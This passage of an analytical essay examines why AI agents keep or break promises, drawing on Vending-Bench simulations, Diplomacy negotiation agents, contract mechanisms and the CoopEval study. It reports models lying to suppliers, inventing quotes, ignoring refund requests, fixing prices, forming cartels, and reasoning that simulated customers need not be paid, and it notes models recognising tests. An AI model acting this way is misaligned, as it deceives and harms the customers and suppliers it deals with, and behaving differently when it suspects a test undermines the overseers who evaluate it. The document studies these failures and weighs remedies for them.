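| Claude model | Average balance without competitors | Treatment of customers and suppliers | Pacts with rivals |
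|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Withheld a promised refund, lied to suppliers | Organized a cartel of four |
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive | Fixed prices |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | No deception found | Fixed prices less often |
| Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier | Proposed every cartel in five Arena runs |
| Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, ignored refund requests | Broke 11 truces |

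The only model in the table without known deception earned the least, which makes it look as though honesty lowers earnings. The balances for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by $7,945. Both come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 and are for the "Max" setting, which lets a model reason at the greatest length.

Most of the mistakes Andon Labs found in Opus 4.8's runs were unrelated to honesty. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a supplier's "membership", which was more than the difference between the two models' average balances. It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run.

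Changing the reasoning setting from "Max" to "High" nearly doubled Opus 4.8's balance, raising it by almost $2,800 to $5,787. Andon Labs suspects that with less reasoning, the model filled its working memory more slowly and compressed its notes less often, so it remembered things for longer. Opus 4.7, however, earned about $3,000 less on "High". The measured cost of honesty would therefore depend heavily on which setting one compared.

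Refunds cost little by comparison. Sol's $655 in refunds comes to about $109 per run, or 1.5% of its final balance. Opus 5 saved nearly all of that money and still finished behind Sol. In an earlier Arena round, GPT-5.5 also made more money than Opus 4.7, even though GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who had received a faulty item and Opus 4.7 refunded none.

Lying to suppliers is a more plausible source of profit. Opus 4.7, which invented quotes from other suppliers, talked prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. For a drink that sells for $2.15, paying 75 cents instead of $1.50 more than doubles the profit, from 65 cents to $1.40. If even part of that discount came from its lies, honesty towards suppliers could be costly. But Opus 4.7 may have just been the better negotiator, and GPT-5.5 beat it while quoting only real prices.

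Anthropic says it trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, found that this training had contributed to dishonesty, and dropped it for Opus 4.8. The newer model therefore lost practice in bargaining and spotting fraud along with the dishonest habits. Comparing the two models can't show how much of any drop in performance came from honesty rather than inexperience.

Fable 5's results are also evidence against a simple trade-off between honesty and performance, because it lied and colluded more than Opus 4.8 but finished behind it in the Arena. The evidence so far suggests that Opus 4.8 did badly mostly because it was a weak trader, although lying to suppliers may have helped the models that did it.

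A cleaner test would use a single model. In half the runs, Andon Labs could tell it to keep every promise and quote only real prices, and in the rest leave the prompt unchanged. Any consistent difference in the final balance would then be the cost of honesty for that model. Recording refunds, supplier prices and payments to fraudsters separately would show where the cost arose.

### Knowing that the customers aren't real

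Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time", and Andon Labs thought it had probably worked out that it was in a simulation. Fable 5 was more explicit, reasoning in one run that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

This affects what we can conclude from the results. Breaking a promise to a fictional customer disappoints nobody, so a model that would keep its promise to pay a real customer might not pay a fictional one.

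But believing that nobody real is involved doesn't determine how a model behaves. Opus 4.8 was also often aware that it was in a simulation, and Andon Labs found no deception in its runs. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". At least in that run, it applied real-world standards to the simulation and then set them aside.

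Anthropic tested the effect of such awareness more directly, though not in Vending-Bench, by suppressing the internal signals in Opus 4.8 that are associated with recognizing a test. The model's behaviour changed only modestly. However, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could distinguish records of real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. The next model may therefore be able to tell even a more realistic simulation from real use.

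Real shops would give better evidence, but the first one Claude ran, in Anthropic's office in 2025, mainly showed how confused it was. Claude promised to meet customers in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It couldn't keep that promise because it had no body, not because there was a reward for breaking it.

### What the wording allowed

A model could read "do whatever it takes" as permission to cheat. A human manager given the same instruction would probably not think it allowed cheating customers, but might well think it allowed bluffing a supplier. Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 rules, implied permission didn't override the rule against misleading others.

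The wording can't be the whole explanation, because Sol refunded customers in the same contest where Opus 5 ignored them. It could still account for much of each model's behaviour, and Andon Labs would have to run the same models with a milder prompt to find out how much. A test of AI managers, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, suggests that prompt wording can matter. According to TechRepublic, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model.

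Two simulation studies from 2025 vary the pressure more systematically. MoralSim has models play the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each set in three situations where the profitable choice is also morally wrong. It also varies how the other players behave and whether earning too little threatens an agent's survival. No model always acted morally, and how often each did depended on the game, the moral framing, the other players and the risk to its survival. A threat like the one in the Mythos Preview prompt could therefore well change the results of an Arena round.

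The other study, LH-Deception, is closer in length to Vending-Bench. One agent works through a long series of connected tasks for a supervisor agent, whose trust in it can rise or fall as the work goes on. Some events put the first agent under pressure, and an independent auditor then searches the full record for deception. In tests of 11 models, deception increased with pressure and lowered the supervisor's trust, and some models deceived much more than others. The auditor also found chains in which one deception led to another, which a single-question test could not reveal. The study measures deception of all kinds, so it doesn't show how often agents broke promises.

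### Restraint without a conscience

When Opus 4.8 did turn down a cartel, it reasoned that joining would be "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that it generally declined unethical actions out of fear of the consequences. Older models gave ethical reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains from collusion.

Fable 5 would lie and fix prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculated that the model might be responding to how easily others could detect each kind of misconduct, since a quiet price agreement is harder to spot than a false insurance claim. Alternatively, its training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than haggling.

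Under the condition for breaking a promise, g > κ + s, these models may have had a small internal penalty κ and relied on their estimate of the sanction s. Consistent with this, Opus 5 decided in one run to ignore refund emails because doing so would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. The management did nothing to change that estimate. Every agent that reported a rival received the same automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody ever acted on one.

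## Contracts, reputation and sanctions

Where somebody does punish breaches, even an agent with no inner motive can have a reason to keep its word. Suppose that B loses $s$ if somebody catches it breaking its promise to roll, and that the chance of this is $p$. (The expected sanction, which $s$ stood for earlier, is now $ps$.) Not rolling is then worth $14 - ps$ on average. Rolling is worth 10, so keeping the promise pays at least as well when

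$$ps \ge 4.$$

A fine of 4 is enough to deter B if every breach is caught. If only half are caught, the fine has to be 8, and if one in ten is caught, it has to be 40. B may not have 40, and if it can lose no more than the 14 it has just taken, no fine will deter it unless the chance of catching it is at least 2/7.

Fines can also penalize people who did nothing wrong. A can't see whether B rolled, so a fine of $s$ in the original game could depend only on whether A ended up with nothing. That always happens if B doesn't roll, and one time in six if B does. Not rolling is then worth $14 - s$ to B and rolling is worth $10 - s/6$, so the fine has to be at least 4.80 for rolling to be worth as much as not rolling. At that minimum, a B who always rolls still pays 80 cents on average.

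### Punishing broken agreements in Diplomacy

Without a court to impose the fine, the players may have to do it themselves. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once. A unit often needs another unit's support to take a province, so players gain by coordinating, but the rules don't oblige anyone to keep their agreements.

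The agents had learned the game by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers froze what the agents had learned and let them make agreements about the next turn. One protocol let two agents agree to leave each other's territory alone, and the other let them agree on the exact moves each would make. An agent judged a deal by simulating the next turn with and without it. When choosing exact moves, it looked for the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, which favours deals that are good for both.

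| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Baseline Negotiator | Makes agreements and always keeps them |
| Simple Deviator | Makes the same agreements, then moves as if it had made none |
| Conditional Deviator | Breaks an agreement whenever that looks better than the best move that keeps it, assuming the partner keeps its side |
| Binary Negotiator | Keeps its agreements, but makes no more with an agent that has broken one with it |
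| Sanctioning Agent | Keeps its agreements, but works against an agent that has broken one with it |
| Learned Deviator | Keeps its agreements until a good moment to break one, then plays as a Conditional Deviator |

Baseline Negotiators that agreed on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate, and those that could only agree on peace won up to 56% more often. But Baseline Negotiators did badly against agents that broke agreements. Even Simple Deviators clearly beat them, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

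Refusing further deals with a deviator removed much of its advantage, and active punishment removed more. After a breach by agent $j$, Sanctioning Agent $i$ chooses the move that maximizes

$$V_i - \alpha V_j,$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are the two agents' estimated chances of winning and α, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight on hurting the deviator. Suppose one move would leave the Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance of winning and the deviator with 30%, while another would leave them with 18% and 20%. A Baseline Negotiator picks the first. The Sanctioning Agent picks the second, giving up two points to cost the deviator ten. When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

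Conditional Deviators break agreements for the slightest gain, often early in the game, and then face punishment until the end. A Sanctioning Agent never makes another deal with an agent that has cheated it, so a deviator can exploit each partner only once and has to time the breach carefully. The Learned Deviator uses two thresholds to decide when to break an agreement. It waits until the immediate gain is large enough and its opponents are too weak to retaliate effectively. Kramár and colleagues searched for the thresholds that won most often against six Sanctioning Agents.

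The best Learned Deviator kept 99.7% or 99.8% of its agreements, depending on the protocol. In games where it broke one, it did so on average at turn 82 of 101 under the peace protocol and turn 93 of 110 under the other. It won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents under the peace protocol and 1.0% more often under the other.

The Learned Deviator was less trustworthy than its share of kept agreements makes it look, because it saved its breaches for when they mattered most. It won about 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, compared with about 14% for a player in an evenly matched seven-player game. Some of that difference must come from timing, since an agent whose opponents are weak is probably already winning. The search covered only two thresholds, and a deviator that could learn more freely might have found better opportunities.

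The honest agents were designed to be honest. Kramár and colleagues also considered what would happen if Sanctioning Agents could break agreements themselves or stop punishing others. Punishment lowers the punisher's chance of winning, so an agent does better if it leaves punishment to others. The researchers found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not at one. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system may be needed to stop cooperation from eroding.

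### Contracts that change the rewards

Another solution is to make the penalty automatic. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one learning agent proposes a contract before play begins. The contract specifies how much reward each agent will transfer to the others for each action in each situation, and it may include a transfer on signing. The transfers themselves do not change the total reward. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they play the original game.

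In their example, two agents play a prisoner's dilemma under a contract that makes a defector pay the other agent 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel. The table shows one agent's reward.

| Own choice | No contract, partner cooperates | No contract, partner defects | Contract, partner cooperates | Contract, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |

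Without the contract, each agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does, so both end up with −2. The contract makes cooperating the better choice whatever the partner does, which raises both payoffs to −1 and gives selfish agents a reason to sign.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With a rich enough set of possible contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the agents the highest total reward the game allows. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats.) In the proof, the other agents refuse any contract that leaves them worse off than playing without one, so the proposer can get at most the highest total reward minus what the others would earn by refusing. It reaches that limit by proposing a contract that maximizes the total and penalizes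 every departure from the plan enough to deter it.

In the trust game, whoever proposes the contract can take all of the gain from it. Without a contract each player gets 5, and if B rolls they average 20 in total. If B proposes the contract, B can ask A for 5 on signing and agree to pay A at least 4 if B does not roll. B then averages 15, while A still averages only 5. If A proposes it, A can average 15 instead. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair, and that limiting the transfers to make it fairer could lower the total payoff.

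The theorem also assumes that everyone sees the full state of the game, that only one agent makes proposals and that the transfers happen automatically. With two or more proposers, some equilibria can fall short of the best total. The trust game violates the first assumption because the die is hidden, but a payment of at least 4.80 whenever A gets nothing would still give B enough reason to roll.

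The contracts worked well when the agents had time to learn what the contracts were worth. In Cleanup, one of the test games, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and the contract pays an agent for each piece of waste it removes. With four or eight agents, standard training often settled on poor contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues got better results by training the agents under random contracts before teaching them which ones to propose and accept. In the three more complex games, this method almost always matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents. But the researchers designed the form of each contract by hand, and the agents chose only the size of the payment.

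An agent under such a contract can't really break it, because the agent can take any action and the contract only adjusts its reward accordingly. The contract penalizes B for not rolling, but doesn't make B promise to roll. If the penalty is too small, B will accept it and not roll.

### Which mechanisms work for language models

Language models can write contracts in ordinary words. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared contracts with three other mechanisms, using six models and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game in which both players move at once, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers told every model to maximize its own points.

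- With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners every round but saw their new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- With mediation, players could hand their move to a program that acted according to who else had done so. A mediator in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate if both players had delegated and defect if only one had.
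- With contracts, players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did.

For mediation and contracts, each model made a proposal, and all the models voted on which to use. The scores below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulated process in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average score, all models equally common | Average score after selection |
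|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation and contracts. Universal defection can also be an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the models will reach. Contracts did better than mediation mainly because the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate to the mediator. Once selection had made such models rare, the two mechanisms did equally well.

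Contracts could still be hard to write. In this trust game, the second player gains 10 by keeping everything after the first has invested, so a contract has to take away at least that much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote contracts that made cooperation an equilibrium 83% of the time, but the other models did so only 50% to 67% of the time.

Cooperation fell from 0.59 under repetition to 0.32 under reputation, when partners changed. The fuller record lowered cooperation further, although it should have helped, because a bare record of defection doesn't show whether an agent cheated an honest partner or punished a dishonest one. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet, which gives an agent little reason to build a good reputation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly. So a company can't assume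 that publishing its agents' records will make other agents reward the honest ones.

These results come from agents that were instructed to be selfish and made no promises beyond the contracts. Most of the reasons the models gave for cooperating appealed to their own interest. Without a mechanism, all of the models except GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Their cooperation therefore probably depended on the mechanism, and a developer shouldn't expect it to continue without it.

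The mechanisms also work for agreements that hurt outsiders, a risk that Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. An enforceable contract would have held Sol to the $2.15 price it had agreed on with its rivals, and customers would have paid more.

### Does enforcement weaken the inner motive?

An inner motive and a sanction can add up. B does at least as well by keeping its promise when $\kappa + ps$ is at least 4, where κ measures B's own aversion to breaking its word, p is the chance that a breach is detected, and s is the fine. Suppose one breach in four is detected. If B has no such aversion, the fine must be at least 16, which is more than the 14 B has taken. If κ is 3, a fine of 4 is enough.

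People seem to do best when they can both talk and punish. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, had groups share a resource that each member was tempted to overuse. Some groups could talk, some could punish, and some could do both. Ostrom (2010), in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, reports that talking face to face raised earnings considerably, even though members saw only the group's total use and couldn't tell who had broken an agreement. When they suspected a breach, they could only scold the whole group.

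In the groups that could punish but not talk, members paid a fee to fine one another. The fines reduced overuse, but members imposed so many that the costs cancelled much of the benefit, and a few fines looked like revenge. Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own system of fines did best. They had few breaches to punish and earned 90% of the maximum even after paying the fines. Because these groups chose to use fines, they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

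A later experiment casts doubt on the value of the fines. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* used a similar setting and found that letting players punish one another did not increase cooperation, whether or not they could also make agreements. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better. Talk helped in both experiments, even though selfish players should ignore it.

Enforcement can even do harm if it makes people care less about their word, which economists call crowding out. A sanction helps only if it adds more to the incentive to keep a promise than it removes. Suppose that B has a κ of 5 and so keeps its promise without any sanction. A fine with an expected cost of 1 would raise B's total incentive to 6 if κ stayed the same. But if B comes to see the fine as the price of not rolling, and κ falls to 2, the total is 3 and B breaks the promise.

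*Compensation and Incentives to Breach* used a trust game in which the second player could abandon the first for a better deal elsewhere, and measured how good that deal had to be. Second players were willing to leave for less when there was a contractual remedy, such as compensation for the first player. When the remedy was compensation, first players expected this greater willingness to leave, and they also punished less. Those who left may have felt that compensation settled what they owed.

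Ostrom also describes an experiment with Colombian villagers who decided how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. Five villages could discuss the problem, while five others faced a rule limiting their harvest, with a 1-in-16 chance of an inspection each round and a private penalty for exceeding the limit. Those under the rule took more than those who could talk. Ostrom counts this among the evidence for crowding out, but the comparison may only show that talking works better than a weak rule. With a 1-in-16 chance of detection, the trust game would need a fine of 64.

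An AI agent has no obvious reason to resent a fine, and a κ written into its reward stays the same when a developer adds sanctions. Training could still produce something like crowding out. If a fine makes keeping the promise the choice with the higher reward in every training episode, the attempts that keep the promise rank first with or without κ, so the agent can learn to keep promises only when it expects a fine. To teach it to keep promises when it expects no fine, the developer would have to include episodes without any outside sanction, in which κ alone makes keeping the promise worthwhile. The developer could measure the effect of these episodes by comparing agents trained with and without them in a test where nobody punishes breaches.

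### Breaches that sanctions miss

Diplomacy players see one another's moves after every turn, so a partner notices every breach. Many promises are harder to check. For example, a shop's agent might promise to keep a supplier's prices confidential, then show them to the supplier's competitor to get a discount. The supplier may never find out. If one in a hundred such breaches is discovered, it takes a fine of 400 to offset a gain of 4, and if none is discovered, no fine is large enough.

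Sanctions that withhold future business also fail when there is none to withhold. If A and B both know which round of a repeated trust game is the last, B has nothing to lose by breaking its promise in that round, so A declines to deal with B. By backward induction, the same holds in every earlier round. An agent that can open a new account after each breach is in a similar position, because others can't link the new account to its past breaches.

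Some partners also can't retaliate, or would lose too much by doing so. The Learned Deviator waited for opponents in this position. A customer owed a small refund is in the same position, since pursuing the claim may take more time than the money is worth. A marketplace could punish the shop on the customer's behalf, but only if the customer reports the breach and somebody investigates. Bonnie, who never got her $3.50 refund, had no such help. When $ps$ is zero, an agent that cares only about its balance pays Bonnie only if its κ is at least $3.50.
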